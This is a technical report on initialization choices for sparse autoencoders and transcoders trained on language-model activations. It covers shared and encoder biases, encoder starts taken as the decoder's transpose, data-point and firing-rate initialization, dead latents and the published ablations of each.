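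The rescaling makes it possible to estimate how quickly the biases can learn an offset. When gradients keep the same sign, Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. At Anthropic's default of 0.00005, a decoder bias entry takes about 20,000 steps, a tenth of the default 200,000-step run, to move from 0 to 1. Most entries should not have to move much further, because a d-dimensional vector of length √d has entries with a root mean square of 1. But if one dimension had a mean of 20, its bias entry would take 400,000 steps, twice the length of the run.

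The encoder biases need to move less, at least initially. The mean has length at most √d, so its dot product with a random encoder row of length 0.1 is typically 0.1 or less. An encoder bias can cancel this offset in about 2,000 steps if the latent fires often enough. But if the offset keeps the latent's pre-activation negative on every input, its encoder bias never changes.

Few of Anthropic's latents seem to have had this problem, because fewer than 1% were dead at the end of training. The team trained autoencoders with up to several million latents on MLP and residual-stream activations. Its 2023 setup had often produced many dead or nearly identical latents at large widths. A shared bias was evidently not necessary for a low death rate on these models. But Anthropic also initialized the encoder as the decoder's transpose, introduced the sparsity penalty gradually and changed the learning-rate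 schedule, so the improvement is only weak evidence about the effect of removing the bias.

### How little the early recipes tested

Other groups kept parts of the 2023 design. Gao and colleagues use the shared bias and start it at the geometric median of a sample, citing Bricken and colleagues. According to Simon and colleagues, Gao's group says only that centering helps training and does not include an ablation. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which trains autoencoders on text embeddings, does the same. It reports that the initial magnitude of the encoder weights had minimal impact, but this result does not cover the bias. Dead latents appeared only in its models with k = 16 and were gone by the end of training, though those runs also used an auxiliary loss to revive them.

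Lieberum and colleagues keep the shared bias b but start it at zero, which shows that subtracting a bias and starting it at the centre of the data are separate decisions. A proper test would need to vary the two separately, with the initial weights, data and revival method held fixed, and then compare the mean with the geometric median as starting values.

None of the Anthropic recipes provides such a test. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, who describe the 2025 recipe, say they have not extensively ablated their decisions either. The evidence from 2023 to 2025 is therefore very thin. It consists of a toy result without published measurements and several working recipes that differ in too many other ways to compare.

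Simon and colleagues tested centering in 2026 and found that it made little difference on GPT-2 but greatly reduced dead latents on some protein models.

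## OpenAI's 2024 test of starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose

A good starting bias centres the data, but the starting weights determine which direction each latent initially detects and which direction it writes. Gao and colleagues published an ablation of the weight initialization in June 2024. Their recipe starts each encoder row parallel to its decoder column, then trains both without tying them. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe uses the same initialization, and the OpenAI team cites it as concurrent work.

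### The starting weights in OpenAI's recipe

Gao and colleagues ran the ablations on GPT-2 small, using the residual stream at layer 8, three quarters of the way through the model. They first subtracted the average of each activation vector's 768 entries from every entry, then rescaled the vector to length 1. This differs from the mean-centering in the previous section, and the shared bias still has to account for the average vector of the dataset.

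OpenAI initializes the decoder columns in uniformly random directions with length 1, then rescales them to length 1 after each training step. The encoder rows start in the same directions as the decoder columns. The ReLU baselines use PyTorch's default length for these rows, while the TopK autoencoders use a length that makes the initial reconstructions as long as the inputs.

The TopK encoder in the main part of the paper has no encoder bias at all:

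z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

Gao and colleagues tested leaving out the encoder bias with 131,072 latents and k = 32. This did not change the final reconstruction error but slowed convergence slightly. They suspect the encoder's learning rate contributed to the slowdown but did not investigate. Without an encoder bias, training can lower a latent's pre-activations only by changing its encoder row or the shared bias.

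### What the ablations found

The test of dead latents used about 2 million latents and k = 32. If all the latents fired equally often, each would fire about once in 65,000 tokens. The team counts a latent as dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens, and in that time an equally used latent would fire roughly 150 times. So having this many latents would not by itself make a latent fire rarely enough to count as dead.

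Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died, which would leave only about 200,000 in use. With transpose initialization, AuxK, or both, the number of dead latents spiked early in training and then generally fell. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to combining the two.

The number can fall even without AuxK because changes in other latents or in the shared bias can revive a dead latent.

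A second ablation measured reconstruction error with 131,072 latents and k = 32. Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose reduced the error substantially. The special scaling of the encoder had no effect with the transpose start and slightly increased the error without it.

Only 7% of latents were dead in the paper's largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and used both methods. The 90% and 7% figures are not a before-and-after comparison, because the first comes from GPT-2 small and the second from GPT-4, with a different number of latents. The team also lacked the compute to train the largest autoencoder to convergence. Still, 7% is low for that size, even though it amounts to more than a million dead latents. According to Gao and colleagues, an Anthropic autoencoder with 34 million latents had only 12 million alive.

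### Separating the transpose start from AuxK

Gao and colleagues plot the transpose start and AuxK separately, but their text gives percentages of dead latents only for using neither method and for using both. They also write that AuxK eliminates almost all dead latents by the end of training, but the recipe they describe already includes the transpose start.

Later experiments show how much AuxK adds to the transpose start. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of an attention layer in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. They started every encoder as the decoder's transpose and both biases at zero. The dead-latent counts below are averages over three seeds and use the same 10-million-token definition.

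| k | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK | Normalized error without AuxK | Normalized error with AuxK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20,395 (62%) | 37 | 0.363 | 0.343 |
| 50 | 16,144 (49%) | 55 | 0.334 | 0.322 |
| 60 | 12,239 (37%) | 76 | 0.311 | 0.306 |
| 70 | 8,855 (27%) | 115 | 0.293 | 0.291 |

On these activations, initializing the encoder as the decoder's transpose was not enough to keep the latents alive. AuxK brought nearly all of them back, but they did little to improve the reconstruction. At k = 70, more than 8,000 extra live latents lowered the error by less than 1%.

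None of these runs started with independent encoder and decoder weights, so they don't show how many latents the transpose start saved. They do show that its success depends on where the activations come from, and OpenAI tested it only on residual streams. In another set of runs at layer 23, with k = 32 and apparently without AuxK, judging by the death rates, Wang and colleagues found 70% of latents dead on the attention output and 0.26% on the residual stream.

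Papers from 2026 often combine transpose initialization with an auxiliary loss. For example, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) samples the encoder weights first, copies their transpose into the decoder with each column rescaled to length 1, and adds an auxiliary loss with the usual weight of 1/32. Such recipes don't show what the starting weights contributed on their own.

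*Aligned Training* (2026) reports near-zero dead latents without resampling or an auxiliary loss. Roughly 20% of the latents were dead in its standard ReLU autoencoders with about 4,000 latents, and its method nearly eliminated them on both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. It reports the same effect for TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with about 65,000 latents. But the method constrains the weights throughout optimization, so these results are weak evidence about a constraint applied only at initialization.

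### Why matching the directions helps

Gao and colleagues do not show mathematically why starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose helps. The calculation below is original to this report and begins with a single latent.

Let w be the latent's encoder row and v its decoder column, both of length 1, and let x be the input after the autoencoder has subtracted the shared bias. If only this latent is active, the reconstruction of x is (w·x)v. Compared with reconstructing nothing, the squared error changes by

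Δ = −2(w·x)(v·x) + (w·x)²

The first term is the gain from writing something that the input contains, and the second is the loss from writing a vector of that length, whatever its direction.

Suppose the inputs have squared length d and no preferred direction. Then w·x has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1.

- If v = w, the product (w·x)(v·x) is just (w·x)², and Δ averages −2 + 1 = −1.
- If v is independent of w, the product averages 0, and Δ averages +1.

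These averages stay the same if they include only inputs on which the latent fires. A matched latent therefore lowers the error from the first step, while an independent one raises it.

The gradient gives the direction of training. With z = w·x, the derivative of the squared error with respect to the activation is

2z − 2(v·x)

For a matched latent, this gradient is exactly zero because z equals v·x, so the latent already fires at the best strength for its direction. For an independent latent, it averages 2z, which is positive when the latent fires, so gradient descent lowers the activation. Training therefore starts by pushing the activations of independent latents towards zero, which is close to Anthropic's hypothesis about how its nearly silent latents formed.

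Some independently initialized latents can survive that push. A latent's decoder column v also moves towards the inputs on which the latent fires, and those lie, on average, along w. If the latent keeps firing for long enough, v turns towards w and the latent starts to help. An independently initialized latent therefore has to learn a useful direction before it goes silent, while the transpose start gives it one from the beginning.

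#### Adding TopK and interference

The one-latent calculation does not account for TopK's non-random selection of latents or for interference between the selected latents, both of which matter in a real autoencoder.

OpenAI's second ablation used 131,072 latents, k = 32 and 768 dimensions. If inputs again have no preferred direction, a typical pre-activation has a size of about 1, but the 32 largest average about 3.7. Their squares average about 14, so each selected latent helps or harms about 14 times as much as a random one would.

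With matched directions, the 32 latents would together remove about 58% of the squared error if they did not overlap. But TopK picks columns that all point partly towards the input, so their contributions overlap. This adds back about 33 percentage points, leaving a normalized error of about 0.75. With independent directions, the columns have no tendency to align with the input or each other, and the error is about 1.58, roughly twice as high as with the transpose start.

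Real activations have preferred directions, and a latent that points away from all of them won't fire, however well its encoder and decoder match. The calculation explains how training first moves the latents that do fire, but it doesn't cover what happens after training has made them specialize, or explain the exact share of latents that die.

### How long the starting weights should be

Under TopK, multiplying all the encoder rows by the same positive number does not change which latents win. It changes only the size of their activations, and so the length of the reconstruction. The same calculation gives the starting error for different lengths:

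| Length of each encoder row | Error with transpose start | Error with independent directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (PyTorch's default) | 0.63 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| Chosen to match the input's length | 0.78 | 2.00 |

The matching length is about 1.04 for the transpose start and 1.31 for independent directions. The value of 2.00 arises because the squared distance between two unrelated vectors of equal length is twice their squared length.

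If OpenAI's ablation compared its scaling with PyTorch's default, these numbers fit the result quite well. When the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose, the two row lengths give fairly similar initial errors, and training could easily remove the difference. If the encoder and decoder directions are independent, longer encoder rows amplify decoder columns that add the wrong vectors to the reconstruction.

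Gao and colleagues note that this scaling is optimal at initialization in the limit of infinitely many latents. With enough random directions, the top k would all be nearly parallel to the input. Each could reconstruct it alone, so dividing every activation by k would give an almost perfect reconstruction before any training. But autoencoders approach this limit extremely slowly as latents are added. In 768 dimensions, the 32 rows most aligned with the input, out of 131,072 random ones, have a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with it. With 2 million rows, the similarity is still about 0.16.

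Other TopK experiments, including those on text embeddings in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, give some support to the finding that length matters little. Wang and colleagues searched for the decoder length that minimized the initial reconstruction error, then found that length had little impact within a reasonable range. A uniform draw with a fixed bound, as in Anthropic's 2025 recipe, gave similar results.

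#### Why ReLU is more sensitive

Under ReLU, about half of all n latents fire on each input at the start, not just k of them. If every encoder row and decoder column has length s, their contributions add up to roughly

x̂ ≈ s² (n / 2d) x

The reconstruction's length now depends directly on the number of latents. With 32 latents per dimension, a starting length of 1 gives a reconstruction 16 times as long as the input, while a length of 0.05 gives one 4% as long. At 0.1, a length Anthropic considered reasonable in most cases, the reconstruction becomes longer than the input above 200 latents per dimension. This may help explain why Anthropic worried about the initial loss in very wide autoencoders.

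*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) provides a practical counterexample to the claim that starting length hardly matters. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations from two or more sources with one set of latents. The study's two crosscoders reconstructed activations from the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Both had 73,728 latents, or 32 per activation dimension, and started the encoder as the decoder's transpose. The one with an L1 penalty started at length 0.05 and the BatchTopK one at length 1. The researchers call the starting length crucial for convergence and recommend tuning it.

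The ReLU estimate gives a likely reason for the difference. A length of 1 is tolerable when only the largest activations count, but it makes the first reconstructions far too long when half of the latents contribute. (With two models feeding the same latents, the crosscoder's reconstructions would be roughly twice as long again.)

A sparse autoencoder can recover from a bad starting scale. OpenAI's ReLU baselines started with decoder columns of length 1 and encoder rows at PyTorch's default length. By the same estimate, a baseline with 32,768 latents would initially have produced reconstructions about 12 times too long. The baselines generally ended with few dead latents, although those on GPT-2 small had four rounds of resampling.

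An encoder row's length also affects how fast it can turn. Adam takes steps of about the same size whatever the row's length, so one step perpendicular to the row turns a row of length 0.1 about ten times as far as a row of length 1. Short rows can therefore reach new directions sooner, but they are also more easily moved away from a good one.

### Why transcoders need a different start

A transcoder has the same hidden layer as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of a network component, usually an MLP layer, and predicts that component's output. Its encoder rows detect directions in the input space, and its decoder columns write directions in the output space.

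If the encoder's input and the decoder's output have different dimensions, the encoder's transpose has the wrong shape to be the decoder. Even if the dimensions are equal, there may be no good reason to use the transpose, because a direction that is useful for detecting a feature before an MLP need not be the direction the MLP writes in response.

The one-latent calculation makes this more precise. Let y be the output that the transcoder should predict. Firing the latent changes the squared error by

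Δ = −2(w·x)(v·y) + (w·x)²

With v = w and random directions, the average is 1 − 2(x·y)/d. If x and y both have squared length d, then (x·y)/d is their cosine similarity. So the transpose start lowers the error only if the component's input and output have an average cosine similarity above 0.5. An autoencoder always meets this condition because its input and target are the same vector. In a transcoder, an average similarity between 0 and 0.5 still makes the transpose better than an independent draw, but a negative one makes it worse.

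The shared bias has the same problem. Subtracting one vector from the input and adding it to the output makes sense when both have the same mean, but a transcoder's input and output generally have different means.

#### Starting the decoder at zero

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, avoid choosing any output directions in advance. Their skip transcoder adds a linear path from input to output alongside the sparse latents:

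f(x) = W_2 TopK(W_1 x + b_1) + W_skip x + b_2

The transcoder's decoder, W_2, and its skip weights, W_skip, both start at zero, and the output bias b_2 starts at the mean of the MLP's outputs. The transcoder therefore initially predicts that mean for every input.

This removes the initial pressure on latents to stop firing. Because the decoder column v is zero, a latent that fires adds nothing to the reconstruction and so can't make it worse. Its encoder row gets no gradient on the first step, because that gradient is proportional to the decoder column. The column does get a gradient, which moves it towards the difference between the outputs when the latent fires and the mean output. The decoder can therefore learn what the latent should add before the latent's own output affects the encoder.

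A latent still has to reach the top k to benefit. If it never does, its decoder column stays at exactly zero, because Paulo and colleagues use no auxiliary loss to revive it. In their main comparison, skip transcoders also differ from sparse autoencoders in their prediction target and added linear path, so their better results are not evidence for the zero start in particular.

#### Transposes in newer transcoders

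Some recent transcoders do use the transpose. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of circuits in diffusion models, trains transcoders with 3,072 input and output dimensions and 49,152 latents. It draws the decoder weights from a Kaiming uniform distribution, copies their transpose into the encoder, and starts both biases at zero. A small network in each transcoder rescales and shifts the encoder's input according to the diffusion step. This network's output layer starts at zero because otherwise it strongly perturbs the input and disrupts early training.

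*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses the transpose only when the input and output dimensions are equal. When they differ, it applies a QR decomposition to the encoder weights, which turns them into perpendicular vectors. If this gives too few directions for the output space, it adds random Gaussian vectors and repeats the decomposition, then trims or pads the result to fit the decoder.

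The stated aim is to ensure orthogonality and prevent a degenerate start. Orthogonal columns would reduce interference, but they don't solve the matching problem. The procedure doesn't use any information about which outputs accompany which inputs, so a column it produces may be no better matched to what its latent detects than a random one.

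## Anthropic's 2025 recipe: weights blended from data and encoder biases set by firing rate

In 2025, Anthropic published two ways to initialize a sparse autoencoder using the activations it will reconstruct, which random and orthogonal initialization don't use. In the January recipe, each encoder bias is set so that its latent fires on a fixed share of inputs. An October note describes how to build the weights from sampled activation vectors.

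The January recipe uses random weights, and the October note gives no rule for the biases. Neither includes a test of data-based weights combined with firing-rate biases. *Training SAEs* (Stevens, 2025), a practitioner's guide, lists the two methods together, which makes them easy to mistake for a single recipe. Stevens uses the data-based weights with ordinary Kaiming values for the encoder bias.

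### Restarting dead latents from data

Bricken and colleagues had already taken starting values from data in 2023, when they resampled dead latents. Their procedure has six steps:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on a random sample of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
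4. For each dead latent, draw an input with these probabilities, rescale it to length 1 and make it the new decoder column.
5. Point the encoder row in the same direction, with a length of 0.2 times the average for live latents, and set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for every parameter that changed.

All four rounds took place in the first tenth of the million training steps. Squaring the loss concentrates sampling on the inputs with the highest loss, because an input with three times the loss is nine times as likely to be drawn.

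The short encoder row limits interference with latents that already work. Suppose the encoder rows of live latents have an average length of 1, and a restarted latent receives an input x that lies along its new decoder column. If the other latents already reconstruct x perfectly, a row of length 1 adds a second copy of x, for a squared error of ‖x‖². A row of length 0.2 adds a fifth of a copy, which makes the squared error 25 times smaller. If no other latent reconstructs x, the short row still removes 36% of the squared error.

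Bricken and colleagues found that resampling lowered the total loss and produced more latents that were likely to be interpretable. It did better than leaving dead latents alone or redrawing their weights from the Kaiming uniform distribution. The comparison with redrawing suggests that data directions work better than random ones, but Bricken and colleagues give no figures for it, and the two methods may also have produced encoder rows of different lengths. Resampling still caused sudden spikes in the loss, and doing it too often made training diverge.

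*My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, based on experiments with Nanda's one-layer model, ranks five parts of the recipe by importance. The number of latents comes first and resampling second. Lowering the learning rate and warming it up again, both at the start and after each resampling, comes third.

### Starting every latent from data

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* (2023), Pierre Peigné tried initializing the whole dictionary with data vectors. He generated data with 256, 512 or 1,024 features in 128 dimensions and gave the autoencoder one latent per feature. He measured progress by the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent, averaged over the features.

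This average started above 0.60 with raw data vectors as the dictionary and below 0.30 with orthogonal initialization, his baseline. These are roughly the values expected from geometry. A vector made of s equally strong, perpendicular features has a cosine of 1/√s with each of them, or 0.58 for three features. The closest of 256 random directions in 128 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.25 with a given feature.

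Starting from raw data reached an average of 0.95 sooner than the baseline with 256 and 1,024 features, but not with 512. The orthogonal start was always faster at reaching averages above 0.95. Peigné's explanation is that these final gains depend on rare features, which are either missing from a random sample of the data or obscured by common ones.

He therefore tried three ways of collecting rare features for part of the dictionary:

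- subtracting the batch average from a random data vector;
- grouping the data into clusters and subtracting the cluster's centre from one of its members;
- picking outliers.

In the best case, with 5% of the dictionary from the cluster method, training reached 0.99 about 10% sooner than with the orthogonal start. The results varied erratically as that percentage changed, and Peigné calls them weird and not very conclusive.

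The initial lead is probably smaller on a language model, whose activation vectors contain many more features at once. A vector made up of 64 equally strong features has a cosine of 0.125 with each, while the closest of 131,072 random directions in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.16 with any given feature. So initializing from data would need some other advantage on real activations, such as keeping latents out of directions that the activations hardly use.

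### Anthropic's blend of data and noise

Two years later, Anthropic tested the idea on a production language model. Its October 2025 note calls the method data-point initialization. For an autoencoder with n latents, it samples n activation vectors, computes their mean μ, and gives latent i the encoder row

w_i = p(x_i − μ) + (1 − p)r_i

Here x_i is the latent's sampled vector, r_i is a random vector from Kaiming initialization, and p is a number between 0 and 1. The decoder starts as the encoder's transpose. The initial weights come entirely from data when p = 1, and p = 0 gives the random transpose initialization from the previous section. Peigné's crudest method for rare features, subtracting the batch average, is the first half of this formula. In his 512-feature experiments, it outperformed raw data when it supplied between 0.5% and 10% of the dictionary.

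Latent 3 from the earlier example shows what the blend can do. Take x − b = (2, 1) as the centred data point and the latent's old encoder row as r:

| p | Encoder row | Pre-activation on (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2 |
| 0.4 | (0.44, −0.08) | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | (1.48, 0.64) | 3.6 |

The latent fires on its own data point whenever p is above 2/7. In hundreds of dimensions a much smaller p is enough, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the data point and can barely cancel it. OSU NLP Group's *Datapoint Initialization*, the documentation of a training library, says the method is meant to start each latent with a region of inputs where it wins and receives a gradient. Firing is guaranteed only if the encoder's inputs are centred, and subtracting μ from the weights does not centre them.

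#### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic used p = 0.8 for sparse autoencoders trained on a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that had only been pretrained. In the largest, with 524,000 latents, data-point initialization lowered L0 by about 17% and mean squared error by about 4%. An autoencoder can usually lower one of these by letting the other rise, so lowering both is a real improvement. Results on other language models were consistent with this. Anthropic also tried sampling the data in tranches and copying blocks of the initialization, but neither consistently beat the basic method.

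The gains were smaller for weakly causal crosscoders, at about 1% for L0 and 2.3% for squared error, with p = 0.4. Anthropic's crosscoders read from and write to several layers of one language model. In the weakly causal kind, each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones. In the note, Anthropic does not explain the lower p or the smaller gains. One possibility is that a direction from the layer a latent reads is a poorer guess for the later layers it also writes to, as in a transcoder.

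This is the best direct evidence for data-based weights on real activations, but it is preliminary. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like results a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting. Anthropic reports no dead-latent counts, learning curves or differences between seeds, so we can't infer faster training from the lower final error or more surviving latents from the lower L0.

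Anthropic's explanation is that activations are spread unevenly over the space, so initializing latents from data points places them where activations are dense. Wang and colleagues provide some independent support. They trace dead latents to activations that use few directions, and they found that initializing latents within those directions left fewer of them dead.

#### What p means depends on length

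How much of the starting direction comes from data depends on p, the relative lengths of x_i − μ and r_i, and the angle between them. If the two vectors have equal length and are perpendicular, w_i lies 14 degrees from the data direction at p = 0.8 and 56 degrees at p = 0.4.

But Anthropic's January recipe scales activations to an average length of √d, which is 64 for d = 4,096, while a vector from PyTorch's default Kaiming distribution has a length of about 0.58. If the mean is small and nothing rescales the data points, w_i lies within one degree of the data at either value of p, and its length would be about 51 at p = 0.8. With an equally long decoder column, a single latent would reconstruct its part of the input about 2,600 times too large.

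Anthropic presumably rescales the vectors, but the published steps omit this. Anyone who copies the formula has to choose the vectors' lengths, because p = 0.8 has no definite meaning without them.

### Setting the encoder bias by firing rate

The January 2025 recipe leaves the weight directions random and uses the data to set the encoder biases. Anthropic runs a sample of activations through the initial encoder and sets each latent's bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/n of the sample, where n is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents then fire on each input, whatever the width. Anthropic thinks this is important for avoiding dead latents but reports no comparison with zero biases, which its April 2024 recipe used.

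Let u_i = w_i·x, let q = 10,000/n be the target rate, and let Q_i be the value that u_i exceeds on a fraction q of the sample. The latent fires when u_i + b_enc,i is above its threshold θ, so the right bias is

b_enc,i = θ − Q_i

With n = 1,000,000, q is 1%. If u_i has a Gaussian distribution with mean w_i·μ and standard deviation s_i, it exceeds its mean by 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, and

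b_enc,i = θ − w_i·μ − 2.33 s_i

| Latents | Share of inputs on which each fires | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 131,072 | 7.6% | 1.43 |
| 524,288 | 1.9% | 2.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 2.33 |
| 16,000,000 | 0.0625% | 3.23 |

The rule suits wide autoencoders. With 20,000 latents, it gives the same firing rate as zero biases on centred data, and with 10,000 it requires every latent to fire on every input. The widest autoencoders need a large sample to estimate the firing rate accurately. With 16 million latents, each latent fires only about 62 times in 100,000 inputs, so the estimated rate is uncertain by about 13%.

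#### Why the rule cancels an offset

The firing-rate rule supplies the correction term −w_i·μ, which separate encoder biases otherwise have to learn. It does not require computing μ or making the Gaussian assumption. Adding a constant vector c to every activation shifts every value of u_i, and therefore Q_i, by w_i·c. The bias shifts by −w_i·c, so the pre-activation does not change.

For three latents with s_i = 1 and θ = 0, the rule gives:

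| w_i·μ | Firing rate with zero bias | Bias from the 1% rule | Firing rate with that bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | practically 0% | 9.67 | 1% |
| 0 | 50% | −2.33 | 1% |
| 12 | practically 100% | −14.33 | 1% |

A large offset would leave the first latent dead from the start and the third active on every input. With the 1% rule, all three fire equally often.

The cancellation applies only to the encoder at initialization. Anthropic's decoder bias starts at zero, so the first reconstructions omit the mean μ, which remains in the error e. The gradient on a latent's activation is −2e·v_i. If v_i points away from μ, early training pushes the latent's activation down, even though the latent fires at the intended rate. Initializing the decoder bias to μ would remove that push.

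#### The other parts of the January recipe

Anthropic draws the decoder's entries uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, so each column has length about 0.58. When the input and target are the same, the encoder is initialized to the decoder's transpose multiplied by d/n. By the ReLU estimate in the previous section, this factor would keep the length of the first reconstruction independent of the autoencoder's width, which addresses the concern about very wide autoencoders in the April 2024 recipe.

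It also makes the first pre-activations tiny. For d = 4,096 and n = 1,000,000, their standard deviation is about 0.0024 if the activations have no preferred direction. With a threshold of 0.1, the 1% rule gives a bias of about 0.0945, which is positive because it has to lift the latent almost to its threshold. The active latents then all fire at slightly more than 0.1. Together they reconstruct about 38% of the input, for a normalized error of about 0.4. (The recipe defines t as the logarithm of the threshold and also starts t at 0.1. Taken literally, that makes the threshold 1.1 and the first reconstruction about four times too long, so 0.1 is probably the threshold itself.)

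At these scales, training may quickly overwrite the encoder's starting directions. Adam's first step changes each entry by about the learning rate, and the suggested rate of 0.0002 is about five times the typical initial size of an encoder entry, 0.00004. The recipe mentions no learning-rate warm-up, which would make the first steps smaller. The decoder's entries are about 250 times larger, so their initial values last much longer.

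Two other parts of the recipe protect latents from dying. A "pre-act loss" applies a small penalty to latents that do not fire, which pushes them towards their thresholds. Anthropic found it extremely helpful. The approximate gradient around each JumpReLU threshold also reaches the encoder weights and biases in this recipe, as well as the threshold itself. Its window extends 1 unit to either side of the threshold, so every latent in the example above starts inside it. A silent latent could therefore still learn, and a low death rate under this recipe would not show that the firing-rate biases were responsible.

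### Adapting the biases during training

A firing rate chosen at the start can drift as soon as the weights change. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) control it throughout training with a method called Group Bias Adaptation. Gradient descent trains the weights, but a separate rule sets the encoder biases, which start at zero.

The method divides the latents into equal groups, each with a target firing rate. The default is ten groups with targets spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10% down to 0.1%, so that some latents suit common features and others rare ones. Every 50 steps, the algorithm measures each latent's firing rate and its largest pre-activation r_i since the last adjustment:

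- If the latent fires more often than its target, the rule lowers its bias by a small multiple of r_i, but never below −1.
- If it fires on fewer than one input in a million, the rule raises its bias by a small multiple of the average r among live latents in its group, but never above 0.
- Otherwise the bias stays where it is.

The target is therefore a ceiling. A latent in the 10% group that fires on 0.01% of inputs gets no adjustment. The lower limit of −1 lets a few latents fire above their target, which is necessary if they represent very common features.

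A bias between −1 and 0 leaves a latent dead if its weights give a negative value on every input. Anthropic's rule can make such a latent fire because it allows positive biases.

#### Results on Qwen2.5-1.5B

Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 66,000 latents on the MLP outputs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, at three layers. They used 100 million tokens and gave every method a JumpReLU activation.

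At equal sparsity, Group Bias Adaptation reconstructed the activations about as well as TopK and clearly better than an L1 penalty. It also beat a version with a single group, which suggests that varying the target firing rate across groups helps. Chen and colleagues call the method nearly tuning-free, but lowering the highest target from 10% to 5% increased the reconstruction loss. They recommend setting it between 10% and 50%.

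They also compared only the most strongly or most selectively active latents across three random seeds. TopK was the least consistent, and the L1 penalty was more consistent than Group Bias Adaptation in three of the four comparisons. The summary table in the paper's introduction lists both the L1 penalty and Group Bias Adaptation as consistent, which omits this difference.

These comparisons show that a rule based on firing rates can replace the sparsity penalty without hurting reconstruction. They don't isolate the effect of the starting bias, because the rule keeps changing the bias. The main results also leave out dead-latent counts, so they provide little evidence about how well the rule prevents latents from dying.

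#### The recovery theorem

Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the algorithm, in which all latents share one fixed negative bias, recovers every true feature. On their synthetic data, pre-activations stay roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, so a fixed bias amounts to a fixed firing rate. A bias of −2.33, for example, gives a firing rate of about 1%. The theorem is therefore closer to Anthropic's initialization rule than to the adaptive method they tested on Qwen.

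The proof follows one latent per feature. With enough random latents, at least one starts out noticeably better aligned with a given feature than with any other feature. The negative bias makes this latent fire mainly on inputs that contain the feature. Each update then turns its weight vector towards a weighted sum of the inputs on which it fires. The feature those inputs share adds up in the sum, while the others average out. After a constant number of steps, the cosine similarity between the weight vector and the feature is close to 1.

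This requires strong conditions:

- Each input contains only a few features, and the feature directions are random Gaussian vectors.
- Any two features rarely occur together. With F features, the share of one feature's inputs that also contain the other must be far below 1/√F. This excludes the general and specific pairs that cause absorption.
- All features occur about equally often and are strong enough when they do.
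- The latents' output is vanishingly small, so they do not affect each other during training.
- The number of latents is enormous, at least about F(1/q)^(1/h²), where q is the firing rate and h is the feature's typical strength.

For three equally strong features per input, h² is 1/3. With F = 384 and q = 1%, the bound is 384 million latents. Chen and colleagues used 1,024 latents for 384 features in a synthetic experiment with those settings. They attribute the difference to interaction between latents, which the theorem leaves out. Once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction removes that feature from the error, and other latents stop learning it.

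The width condition also helps explain Peigné's results. In the theorem's units, the best random latent for a feature starts with an alignment of about √(2 ln(n/F)), which is 5.3 with a million latents per feature. A data point with three equal features in 100 dimensions has an alignment of √(100/3), or 5.8, with each of them, even without extra latents. But the proof also requires the latent to be much less aligned with every other feature, so a latent initialized from this data point can still take a long time to align with just one of the three. The random part of Anthropic's blend would break such ties, though Anthropic does not give this as its reason for blending.

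#### Which features a firing rate suits

The theorem also gives a range of suitable firing rates for a feature that occurs on a fraction f of inputs, from f up to about √f at best. When there are far more features than dimensions, the upper limit is d·f. Taken literally, this means a 1% rate suits features that occur on 0.01% to 1% of inputs. Many features in a language model are rarer than that, so starting a million latents at a uniform 1% rate might favour the common ones.

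The synthetic experiments support the same conclusion. When half the features occurred less than 30% as often as the other half, the algorithm recovered far fewer of the rare ones with a single target rate. With several groups, it still recovered a good portion of them even when they occurred less than 10% as often. Anthropic's recipe has no groups, but it sets the rate only at initialization, and the biases can diverge during training.

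### Duplicate latents and a dense start

A random sample of activations contains common content many times. If one token makes up 3% of the text, an autoencoder with 524,288 latents will start about 15,700 of them from that token's activations. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens has a 41% chance of appearing in the sample, and one that occurs once in ten million has a 5% chance.

Latents that start out similar can diverge during training, because latents that compete for the same feature change the error for each other. But two latents with identical weights and biases get the same gradients and stay identical throughout training. Pure data initialization (p = 1) can produce such copies, because a left-to-right language model computes the same activation for a fixed opening token in every text. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, about 512 of the 524,288 latents would start from that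 activation unless the sampling excluded it. Any p below 1 makes these latents differ, at least slightly.

Resampling reduces the problem by favouring inputs with a high loss, but it can create its own duplicates. In the discussion under Peigné's post, a commenter suggested restarting dead latents from badly reconstructed data points, then pointed out that many of those points might contain the same missing feature. If one such feature accounts for 10% of the total squared loss, about 100 of every 1,000 restarted latents will begin on it. Another suggestion from that discussion was to cluster the bad inputs first, which would spread out the restarted latents. Anthropic's 2025 note does not report how many duplicates its method produced.

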